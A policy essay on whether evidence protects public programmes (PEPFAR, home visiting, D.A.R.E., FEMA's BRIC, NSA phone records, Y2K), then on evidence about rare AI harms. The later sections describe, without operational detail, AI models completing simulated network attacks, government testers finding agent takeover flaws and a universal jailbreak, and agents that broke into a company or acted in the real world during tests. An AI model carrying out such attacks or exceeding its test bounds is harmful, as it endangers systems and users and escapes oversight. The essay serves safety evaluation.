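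The services that survived were mostly the ones with visible patients. PEPFAR supported treatment for 20.6 million people in the third quarter of 2025, about the same as a year earlier, but the number of people it tested fell from 21.9 million to 17.2 million over the same period. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV* (2026) reports that spending on prevention fell by 51% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. It also describes an amfAR survey of 166 organisations that had received PEPFAR money, which had closed more than 1,700 clinics and other sites and lost more than 16,000 full-time staff because of cancelled awards.

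Officials may have protected treatment partly because its benefits are easy to count. It is also easier to see who is harmed when a patient's drugs are stopped than when a prevention visit is missed. But politics explains some of the pattern too, because much of the prevention work served gay men, sex workers, transgender people and people who inject drugs. AllAfrica's *New Data Reveals Scale of PEPFAR Disruptions as HIV Services Falter* reports that 77% of the organisations in the same survey had to accept new policy restrictions to keep their funding, and that services for these groups were dropped most often, even where no award had been cancelled.

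Officials then used PEPFAR's own results to defend the cuts. Health Policy Watch's *Researchers dispute US government's upbeat data about PEPFAR's impact on HIV* quotes the State Department's global health bureau as claiming that it had cut spending by 30% while preserving essential care, which "proves the America First Global Health Strategy works". The number of people on treatment is a poor test of this claim, because infections that result from less testing and prevention show up years later, and because other governments covered some of the losses.

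The early forecasts of disaster made this argument easier to believe. Impact Counter's *PEPFAR Program Impact Tracker* estimated about 176,000 deaths in the year after the freeze, by applying average rates to the lost funding. The Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* found that treatment had fallen steeply in some countries and then mostly recovered. It concluded that the true toll was probably well below such estimates, although its data were unverified. A programme that defends itself by citing the harm its closure would cause can lose credibility if others prevent some of that harm.

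PEPFAR's reputation probably helped it keep its congressional funding, since tuberculosis programmes, which also treat a deadly disease with effective drugs, suffered drastic cuts in the same year. But PEPFAR also had a Republican founder, religious supporters and a role in competition with China, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the evidence. Despite that evidence, PEPFAR still lost its authorisation, its main agency and most of its prevention work.

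### Home visiting and the evidence label

The Nurse-Family Partnership shows what happens when lawmakers require evidence by law. In this programme, nurses visit low-income women who are expecting their first child, and keep visiting until the child is two. David Olds, who designed it, tested it in randomised trials in Elmira, New York, then in Memphis and Denver. *Long-term Effects of Home Visitation on Maternal Life Course and Child Abuse and Neglect* (Olds et al., 1997) followed up the Elmira families after 15 years. Mothers visited through pregnancy and infancy averaged 0.29 verified reports of abuse or neglect, compared with 0.54 in the comparison group.

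Both parties took an interest in home visiting. The Bush administration started a small grant programme for it in 2008, and in 2010 Congress created a much larger one, with $1.5 billion over five years, as part of President Obama's health care law. States had to spend at least 75% of their grants on types of home visiting that met a federal standard of evidence. They could spend the rest on promising new types, as long as they evaluated them.

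The standard was not very strict. A programme could meet it with a single good study showing statistically significant benefits in two of eight areas, such as child health and school readiness. Suppose a trial of a useless programme measures five independent outcomes in each area. Each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so each area has about a 12% chance of showing at least one, and there is about a 24% chance that two or more areas will. More than 20 types of home visiting eventually qualified, which gave the federal programme many more defenders than the Nurse-Family Partnership had alone.

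Later studies found weaker results than the early trials. In England, Robling and colleagues (2016) found that a version of the nurse programme for teenage mothers had no effect on any of its four main outcomes, which included smoking in pregnancy and birth weight. A federal evaluation of four types of home visiting, with about 4,200 families, reported in 2019 that the effects were generally small, with a significant benefit on four of 12 main outcomes. In July 2022 McConnell and colleagues published a trial of the Nurse-Family Partnership with 5,670 women in South Carolina. Poor birth outcomes were about as common among women offered the visits (26.9%) as among the others (26.1%).

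Five months later, Congress renewed the federal programme with support from both parties and set its funding to double from $400 million a year to $800 million by 2027. The budget was not growing in line with the measured effects. The increase was not necessarily a mistake, since small benefits can be worth paying for and the South Carolina trial had tested only some of what the visits are supposed to achieve. Calling the programme "evidence-based" seems to have helped it win support from both parties, and by 2022 every state had families, nurses and agencies with a stake in it.

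### Support without results

D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) lasted for decades without good results. The Los Angeles police and school district started it in 1983. Uniformed officers taught children about drugs and how to refuse them, and by the 1990s the programme had reached about three-quarters of American school districts. Ennett and colleagues (1994) combined eight evaluations and found that the programme reduced drug use by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations. Later reviews found even smaller effects.

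Schools kept teaching D.A.R.E. anyway. *Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation* (Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, 2005) reports interviews with local officials about why. Many had never expected a few lessons to stop teenagers from taking drugs. They valued the friendly contact between children and the police, which most evaluators treated as a side issue, and they trusted what they had seen in their own schools. D.A.R.E. had supporters in every town with a police department, and parents could see an officer in the classroom.

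Evidence eventually had some effect. In 1998 the federal Department of Education began requiring schools to spend its drug-prevention grants on programmes backed by research. The same three researchers found that this rule pushed some districts to drop D.A.R.E., including districts where officials still liked it. D.A.R.E. later replaced its curriculum. The evaluations had been public for years by then, but they had the most effect once schools could lose money by ignoring them.

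### What a few histories can show

The three cases are enough to disprove a general rule. D.A.R.E. shows that a programme can keep support from both parties without evidence that it works, and PEPFAR shows that even excellent evidence doesn't protect every part of a programme from a hostile administration. But the cases can't show how much evidence helps on average, because we can't observe how PEPFAR would have fared without its results, or D.A.R.E. with better ones.

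The three programmes are also a biased sample, because they all became large and famous and had organised supporters. The most useful comparison for AI safety would be a programme with strong evidence and almost no supporters. Some must have existed, but they probably closed early and had little written about them.

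## Programmes whose benefit is an event that did not occur

PEPFAR's managers could count the people taking HIV drugs. When a programme exists only to stop something from happening, its supporters have nothing similar to count, so they have to persuade people with an estimate of the harm it avoided. American officials have used such estimates to defend disaster grants, the mass collection of telephone records and the repair of computers before the year 2000. The estimate for disaster grants has mostly stood up to scrutiny. The one for telephone records was discredited within a year, and people still dispute the one for computer repairs.

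### Six dollars saved for every dollar spent

At the direction of Congress, the National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit organisation, studied whether federal spending on reducing disaster damage paid for itself. In 2005 it reported that each $1 of FEMA grants made between 1993 and 2003 saved $4 in future losses. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (Porter, Scawthorn and colleagues, 2017) updated the study for the institute and raised the figure to $6. It covered 23 years of grants from FEMA and two other federal bodies for work such as demolishing houses on floodplains, fitting hurricane shutters and strengthening public buildings against earthquakes.

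Healy and Malhotra got their estimate of $15 by comparing past spending with actual damage. Porter and colleagues used engineering models to predict future losses with and without each project they analysed, usually over 75 years. They converted both figures to their value today, using a discount rate of 2.2% a year (roughly the cost of borrowing), and divided the difference by the project's cost.

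The full 2019 edition, by Porter, Dash and colleagues, shows the results for individual projects. In Morgan County, Indiana, removing flood-prone buildings cost $2.79 million. The model predicted losses worth $27.71 million without the project and $1.04 million with it, so the ratio of benefits to costs was:

($27.71 million − $1.04 million) / $2.79 million ≈ 9.6

| Hazard | Cost of projects | Estimated benefit | Benefit per $1 |
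|---|---|---|---|
| River floods | $11.6 billion | $82 billion | $7 |
| Wind | $13.6 billion | $70 billion | $5 |
| Earthquakes | $2.2 billion | $5.7 billion | $3 |
| Wildfires | $0.06 billion | $0.17 billion | $3 |
| All | $27.4 billion | $158 billion | $6 |

About half of the total benefit comes from flood projects, but the flood estimate is based on only five of them, with benefit-cost ratios from 1.4 to 12.5. The $7 flood figure is the simple average of those five ratios. Dividing the five projects' total benefit by their total cost gives $5.50, which would lower the figure for all hazards to about $5. Which average is better depends on how the researchers chose the five projects.

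Avoided deaths, injuries and cases of post-traumatic stress make up another 43% of the total. Porter and colleagues valued each avoided death at $9.5 million and gave a life saved decades from now the same value as one saved today. Without these benefits, the $6 would be about $3.30.

The discount rate also matters a lot. Saving $1 a year for 75 years is worth about $37 today at 2.2%, but only $14 at 7%, the higher of two rates that the White House budget office used. On a rough calculation, the higher rate would cut the $6 to between $2 and $4, depending on whether it applied to deaths and injuries. The researchers ran no separate sensitivity tests on the grants because, given their other results and the 2005 study, they thought such tests unnecessary.

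None of these changes alone makes the grants a bad investment. All three together would bring the ratio down to about 1, but that requires giving no value to avoided deaths and injuries. The conclusion that the grants paid for themselves is therefore much more reliable than the figure of $6.

Another problem is the choice of counterfactual. Porter and colleagues compared buildings with and without the work, rather than towns with and without the grant. If a town would have paid for a shelter itself, the shelter still avoids losses, but the grant didn't cause that benefit. The study shows that the work is worth doing, but it is weaker evidence of the impact of federal money.

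Fifteen independent experts reviewed the study and confirmed its results. FEMA was the study's largest sponsor, and 20 of the other reviewers worked for FEMA or advised it, which justifies some suspicion. But the researchers published their assumptions and many of their individual results, including unflattering ones, such as their estimate that 15 of the 25 wildfire grants they could analyse would save less than they cost.

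### How BRIC gained and lost its funding

Congress and the media often cited the earlier figure of $4, according to the National Institute of Building Sciences. Porter and colleagues complained that people had used it to justify every kind of disaster preparation, although it applied only to FEMA's grants.

The $6 figure appeared shortly before Congress created the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme (BRIC) in 2018, through a law that President Trump signed. BRIC helps states and local governments pay for protection before a disaster. Given the timing, supporters probably used the estimate, but that doesn't show it changed any votes. Members of Congress also had local reasons to support such grants. Porter and colleagues estimated that past grants would bring at least $10 million in benefits to every state in the contiguous United States, and at least $10 billion each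 to Louisiana, Texas, New Jersey and New York.

On 4 April 2025 FEMA (2025) announced that it was ending BRIC, which it called "wasteful and ineffective" and more concerned with political agendas than with disaster victims. It cancelled all applications from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 for which it had not yet paid out money. About $882 million would return to the Treasury or be reallocated by Congress, and more than $3.6 billion would stay in a fund for disaster response and recovery. FEMA was moving money from prevention to relief, the kind of spending that wins votes in Healy and Malhotra's data.

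In a later notice, reproduced in HSToday's *Update on FEMA Ending the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities Program*, FEMA added that the programme had shown "a lack of concrete results". The Association of State Floodplain Managers replied that flood protection returns up to $8 for every $1, a figure for flood protection in general rather than for BRIC. Porter and colleagues had studied grants from before BRIC existed, so FEMA could accept their estimate and still argue that BRIC had chosen worse projects or managed them badly.

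The complaint about results had some basis, because BRIC was slow. By FEMA's account, only $133 million of the $1 billion that a 2021 infrastructure law made available for it had gone out. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a blog post, says GAO found review times of seven to nine months. It also reports that FEMA went 11 months without making an award, though the cancellation itself may have caused much of that delay. Slow spending is a problem of outputs and a poor reason to conclude that a finished flood wall doesn't work.

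CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026) reports that both Republican and Democratic lawmakers objected to the cancellation of BRIC, a FEMA disaster mitigation programme. The cancellation affected nearly 700 projects, and two-thirds of the counties that lost money had voted for Trump in 2024. It threatened a $20 million plan to protect a sewage plant in Ocean City, New Jersey, according to NJ Spotlight News' *Will NJ towns get disputed federal funds to prep for weather disasters?* (2025). Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman from the state, defended BRIC by saying that every dollar spent on preparedness saves property and lives.

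A coalition of Democratic-led states sued FEMA on 16 July 2025, and on 11 December Judge Richard Stearns ruled that ending BRIC was unlawful. The states' most effective argument, that FEMA could not abolish a programme Congress had required, had little to do with savings. The judge noted that the states weren't asking him to award any particular grant, or to stop the administration from asking Congress to abolish BRIC. FEMA responded that it had never terminated the programme, although it had announced its termination in April, and accused the Biden administration of turning BRIC into a "green new deal slush fund".

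FEMA then did little to comply, and in March 2026 the judge ordered it again to restore the funding. Later that month it opened applications for $1 billion in new grants, under rules that ended support for planning. Its acting head now said that such work saves lives and reduces the cost of disasters "when done correctly". FEMA attributed the long delay to a "methodical evaluation of the program", according to WHQR's *After multiple court orders, FEMA says it plans to reinstate climate resiliency* (2026). It also said it would fully resume work on existing awards only after Congress ended a lapse in its appropriations, so towns still had to wait despite a court ruling in their favour.

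Evidence of impact probably helped to make BRIC acceptable to both parties, but it didn't stop an administration that disliked the programme from cancelling it. Stalled projects gave the states a reason to sue, and they had legal grounds to do so because BRIC was created by law. A programme that existed only by executive decision would not have had that protection.

### The 54 disrupted plots

In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The records included the numbers involved and the time of each call, but not what people said. The NSA collected them under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 counter-terrorism law, with permission that a secret court renewed about every 90 days. Officials defended the agency's surveillance by saying it had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots.

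The number was less precise than it sounded because it combined different things. It covered both the phone records and a separate programme that targeted the communications of foreigners abroad. Some of the 54 cases involved people supporting terrorist groups, for instance with money, rather than planning attacks. And "helped" could mean anything from discovering a plot to confirming a detail that investigators already had.

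The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency inside the executive branch, could check the number because it had access to classified files. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the Board found that only 12 of the 54 cases involved the phone records. For these, it examined what investigators already knew, what the records had added, and whether investigators could have got the same information another way, such as by asking phone companies for a particular suspect's records.

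Intelligence analysts first came across Najibullah Zazi, who plotted to bomb the New York subway in 2009, by monitoring an al-Qaeda email address. The bulk phone records then supplied a number for one of his associates, but the FBI already knew about that man. Officials could put the case on their list because the plot was real and the records contributed something, but investigators would almost certainly have stopped the attack without them.

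The Board found no case in which the programme had directly led to the discovery of an unknown plot or the disruption of an attack. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group and wasn't planning an attack.

The records had been useful in two smaller ways. They gave investigators extra leads on the contacts of people they already suspected, but the Board thought these leads mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. They also helped show that some foreign plots had no connection to the United States, which saved investigators time. The Board didn't think these benefits justified collecting everyone's phone records.

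The Board recommended ending the programme, which a majority of its members also considered illegal. Free Government Information notes that two of the five members dissented. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that people shouldn't judge a preventive programme only by whether it had already stopped an unknown attack, because it might prove useful in a future emergency.

Brand had a point. If large plots are rare, even a valuable programme might go seven years without catching one, just as a decade without disasters is weak evidence about whether a disaster programme works. But supporters of any programme that has never worked could make the same argument. In public, officials had instead claimed a record of success, and once that record turned out to be weak, it was harder to ask people to trust the programme's potential.

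In 2015 Congress ended bulk collection with votes from both parties. Under the USA Freedom Act, phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to request those linked to specific targets. The agency gave up this replacement in 2019. The Board's findings were only one influence on Congress. Many members objected to the programme on privacy grounds, and a federal appeals court had ruled that the Patriot Act didn't authorise it. Still, the findings made it much harder to argue that Americans had to choose between privacy and safety.

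### The computers that kept working

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read "00" as 1900. People feared that on 1 January 2000 banks, power stations and government payment systems would fail together. Both American parties took the danger seriously. On 2 April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to create a special committee, according to the committee's own *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Robert Bennett, a Republican, led it, with Christopher Dodd, a Democrat, as his deputy. In early 1999 the committee still warned that FEMA's contingency plans were only drafts and that too many company boards saw the problem as purely technical.

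The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the repairs, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. When the date arrived, little went wrong. The most serious American failure may have been at the Pentagon, which temporarily could not process information from some of its spy satellites.

The Senate committee was certain that preparation had prevented a disaster, and it subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". Critics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less and started much later, yet had no disasters either. They argued that those countries would have suffered if the danger had been as great as the committee claimed.

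This is a good way to test a claim about prevention, but the comparison has several problems:

- Countries that spent less often depended less on computers, so they had less to repair.
- They also benefited from other countries' spending. Once a software company had fixed a product for American customers, it could send the same fix to everyone else. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), created under the auspices of the United Nations with World Bank funding, helped governments to work together on the problem.
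- Some failures may have stayed hidden. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said that foreign problems were more common than the press had reported, because many people were too embarrassed to discuss them. He may have been right, but he had chaired the committee that warned of the danger, and embarrassment can hide a faulty payroll more easily than a national blackout.

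The two sides were also partly answering different questions. The critics' evidence suggests that the most expensive repairs weren't necessary, since a country could start late, fix its most important systems and deal with the rest as they broke. It doesn't show that the world could have done nothing. The American repairs could have been well worth the money overall even if the last $20 billion was wasted.

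A company could run a much better test by copying a system, leaving the copy unrepaired, setting its clock forward to 2000 and watching what happened. No prevention programme is likely to get closer to observing what would have happened without it. Programmers did use such tests to find faults, but most of the results stayed inside their organisations. Publishing a sample of a few hundred results, with an estimate of the damage each failure would have done, might have settled much of the argument.

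The lack of proof did little political harm at the time. The work had a fixed deadline, and after it passed, nobody needed to persuade Congress to pay for another year. Bennett's committee disbanded. AI testing has no end date, so its supporters would have to keep defending it through years in which nothing goes wrong.

### Why one estimate held up better than the others

| | Disaster grants | Telephone records | Year 2000 repairs |
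|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Before publication | After officials had used the claim | Little that covered the effort as a whole |
| Published method | Yes | No | No agreed method |
| Individual cases open to checking | Yes, for many projects | Only to people with access to secret files | Mostly inside companies |
| Identifiable local beneficiaries | Hundreds of communities | None | Almost everyone, slightly |
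| Comparison places | Counties with different amounts of spending | None | Other countries, but they shared the repairs |

Access to individual cases seems to have mattered most for finding out the truth. The Board reached a clear answer because it could ask what would have happened in each investigation without the phone records. An outside panel that could see only the total of 54 plots could have said little about it. Readers of Porter and colleagues' study can see that the flood estimate rests on five projects, and can recalculate it. That makes the $6 figure look less certain, but it also makes the whole study harder to dismiss as propaganda.

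Comparing places helps show what a precaution achieved only if one place's precautions don't protect the others. American counties come fairly close to meeting this condition, since a levee in Iowa doesn't protect Florida. Countries preparing for the Year 2000 bug did not meet it where they used the same software, because a fix made for one could protect the others. AI models are closer to the Year 2000 case, because a developer that fixes a flaw after a British test usually fixes it for users everywhere. Countries without a testing institute might then look just as safe as Britain, and critics could use them as evidence that the institute was unnecessary.

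Local beneficiaries matter a great deal to a programme's survival, though they don't make an estimate of its benefit any more accurate. Towns waiting for BRIC money knew what they had lost, and their states could sue. The NSA's phone records programme had few defenders outside the government once the claim that it had stopped plots failed, because nobody could know that it had protected them.

It's risky to draw general rules from three cases, particularly when the programmes differed in so many other ways. The phone records programme, for example, invaded people's privacy and would have had determined opponents even with a better record. But the Board's method would be fairly easy to copy. For each serious flaw that an AI testing institute says it found, a reviewer with access to the developer's records could ask whether the developer already knew about it, whether the developer's own tests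 would soon have caught it, and whether the developer changed the model because of the institute's report. The answers would show how many fixes the institute could fairly claim, which it would be better off knowing before a politician overstates the number. They wouldn't show how much harm the fixes prevented.

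## What tests, trials and incident records show about rare AI harms

Nuclear regulators can use a model of each plant to estimate the probability of a disaster when a generator breaks. Governments have no model that complete for AI, but they do have tests of what AI models can do, trials of what people can do with AI help, records of incidents, experts' forecasts and tests of safeguards. Most of this evidence is about how large the danger is, and much less is about whether government testing, audits or laws reduce it. An institute that asks for money needs to show both.

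### A simulated attack on a company network

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do under set conditions. Britain's AISI built a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", for models to attack. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

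With only ten attempts, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time even if the two checkpoints were equally good. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that network before.

The test networks were easier to attack than most real ones. AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The networks had no defenders or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

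An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that at each of the 32 steps there is a 5% chance that a defender notices and shuts the attacker out. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is then:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

A model that finishes 60% of its attacks on an undefended network would finish about 12% on this defended one. It would finish 43% if the chance of being noticed at each step were 1%, and almost none if that chance were 20%. AISI's result is compatible with all three outcomes because its test doesn't measure how well defenders would do. Even a 12% success rate would be worrying if attackers could cheaply try hundreds of companies.

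AISI drew the suitably narrow conclusion that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that such tests should include active defenders, but in July 2026 AISI said that its simulated networks still lacked them. That month, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models could find weaknesses in software but could not carry out a complete attack on hardened targets by themselves. This is useful evidence about how models perform against well-defended targets, though it comes from the developer and covers only those models.

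A few months without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about the risk of a rare event. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that sceptics have pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but whose launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster.

Capability tests also become less informative as models improve. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could no longer measure how much better a new model was. Institutes therefore have to keep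 building harder tests.

The results are good evidence that a dangerous ability exists and is growing quickly. They give politicians some warning before anyone is harmed, which the record of past disasters can't do. But they don't show whether AISI's work made anyone safer.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

An uplift trial gives more direct evidence about harm by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

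The participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main outcome was whether they completed three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only nine people completed all three, four with AI help and five without.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | With AI help |
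|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and experienced forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI help multiplied the success rate by two and a half, which would worry any government, or that it had no effect or reduced it. This means the trial doesn't prove that AI is no help to novices trying to make viruses.

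The cause is the low number of successes. If AI help had doubled the number from five to ten, the difference of five would have had a standard error of about √(5 + 10), or 3.9. That makes it only 1.3 standard errors, well short of significance. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%:

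n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 320

That is more than four times the number who took part. A trial of a difficult task has the same problem as a record of rare disasters.

Hong and colleagues dealt with this much as nuclear regulators do, by counting smaller, more frequent events. They divided four of the five tasks into 22 steps and found that the group with AI help got further at 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 69% of this group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI help also succeeded about six days sooner in that task. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

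A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. But Hong and colleagues chose the combined analysis after the trial produced few successes, and the 22 steps aren't independent evidence, since a person who gets far in a task passes many of them.

Studies of work done on a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts with AI help had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for a task involving viruses. A committee could therefore hear one witness correctly cite a study in which AI made novices about four times as accurate, and another correctly cite a study that found no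 clear difference.

The results can all be true because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show techniques that are hard to describe. The laboratory trial is more relevant for judging the danger, although it is less precise.

The trial's result could still be wrong in either direction. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the whole project would be harder than the trial suggests. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI help never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. AISI says that novices in its own studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues checked for this link only in the cell-growing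 task and found none. AISI's report gives no figures for its laboratory studies, so it's hard to know how much weight to give them.

The trial's age is a bigger problem. Hong and colleagues finished it in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and AI companies have since replaced the models it used. Hong's team warns against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial doesn't show whether safeguards work either, because Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that block dangerous requests. Adding a third group that used the same models with the filters on would have allowed a comparison between the two AI groups, although the trial would need to be much larger to detect the filters' effect. Zhang and colleagues provide limited evidence on safeguards. About 90% of their participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards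 on the models they used.

### What a rising number of incidents means

Incident records document events that have already happened, unlike tests and trials, which show what could happen. The AI Incident Database is a public website that accepts reports from anyone, though most are news articles. Its editors group reports about the same event into a single incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news. It also counts hazards, events that could have led to harm but didn't.

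Both records depend on what journalists choose to cover. A fake video of a politician is an obvious story, but a company that finds and fixes a dangerous flaw in its own model usually has no reason to tell anyone. Near misses are therefore probably the events most often missing from the records, even though they would teach the most about rare disasters.

The number of incidents in such a record depends on three things:

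recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that in one year AI use doubles, the number of harms per use falls by a quarter, and journalists become twice as likely to report each harm. Recorded incidents would triple (2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3), while actual harms would rise by half (2 × 0.75 = 1.5). A politician who wants regulation could cite the tripling, and one who opposes it could cite the drop in harms per use. The incident record alone isn't enough to work out the change in actual harms or in harms per use, or to decide which figure matters more.

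American nuclear regulators can estimate how often incidents happen because reporting is compulsory and they know how long each reactor has been running. A law requiring AI companies to report incidents would help, but it would make incident counts misleading at first. If the law cut harms by half and raised the share reported from 10% to 40%, recorded incidents would double, and opponents could say the law had made things worse. Before the law takes effect, a government could reduce this risk by estimating how many incidents go unreported.

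A single well-documented incident can still be important because it proves that something is possible. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which showed that such break-ins can happen outside fiction. Estimating how often to expect them is much harder. After an agent in one of AISI's own tests took actions in the real world, AISI cautioned that it had seen only a few events, under very specific conditions, and couldn't yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

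Incident records are evidence of danger, mostly from common harms such as scams and fake images. They are little help in estimating the size of rarer dangers. They could show the effect of a safety measure only if people reported incidents the same way before and after it, or if someone could correct for any change in reporting.

### Forecasts and how to score them

Experts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, a probability that incident records can't provide. They can also combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results, trial results and what they know about people who might want to cause harm.

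The usual way to check forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The average over many forecasts shows how good the forecaster is.

Brier scores, which measure the squared error of a forecast, work badly for rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. After a year without a catastrophe, the first scores 0.0001 and the second 0.000001. After a year with one, they score 0.980 and 0.998. Their scores are almost the same either way, even though a tenfold difference in risk could decide whether a testing institute is worth its budget.

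Forecasters can instead predict things that researchers will soon measure. Before Hong and colleagues had their results, specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, estimated how many participants would succeed. They expected a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rate with AI was 5.2%, and chance could not explain a gap that large. The rate without AI was also lower than forecast, but chance could explain that difference. Hong and colleagues cite other research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science studies.

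Experts do not always exaggerate the danger. Within months, models did better on cyber tasks than AISI's own trend lines had predicted. Experts seem to be poor at predicting both how quickly models improve and how much difference the improvement makes to people in a laboratory, and these errors could push an estimate of the overall risk in opposite directions.

Researchers could also use forecasts to estimate the effect of a safety measure. They could ask experts for the chance of a serious incident with an institute in place and without one, and take the difference as the institute's estimated impact. But only one of the two situations will occur, so nobody can ever score the other forecast. Politicians who distrust the experts would have no reason to accept the estimate.

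### Flaws that government testers found

Tests of safeguards come closest to showing that a safety measure works. In these tests, government staff pose as attackers and report what they find to the developer. Two companies described this work on 12 September 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers from CAISI, the American institute, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that misled the AI could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI found the flaws after the product was on the market, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

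AISI began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, before their release in July and August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. In response, OpenAI changed its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters, and AISI then tested the new versions.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work before and after the release of its models. The government testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to address the underlying weakness instead of only blocking that method. This is probably the most impressive example in either account, since a redesign may stop attacks nobody has thought of yet.

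These are outcomes rather than outputs, because the developers changed their products. Whether the institutes made the products safer overall depends on what would have happened without them, so the Oversight Board's questions about the telephone records apply here too.

OpenAI calls the two flaws CAISI found "novel", which suggests it didn't already know about them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they changed their products because of what the testers reported. It is much less clear whether they would soon have found the flaws anyway, because OpenAI says its biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and Anthropic pays members of the public for reporting flaws.

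A real attacker might not have found the flaw. OpenAI gave AISI information about how its safeguards worked and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI says this helped AISI find some failures that would be much harder for a criminal to discover. Giving government testers this kind of access helps them find more flaws, but it also makes it less certain that each flaw would have led to harm.

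Both companies have reasons to praise the government testers, since praise is easy to give and makes their products look well tested. They also chose which flaws to describe. AISI understandably welcomed the two accounts on the day they appeared, but that doesn't make them independent. A UK government factsheet says that the testing "strengthens safeguards in real systems" but doesn't estimate by how much.

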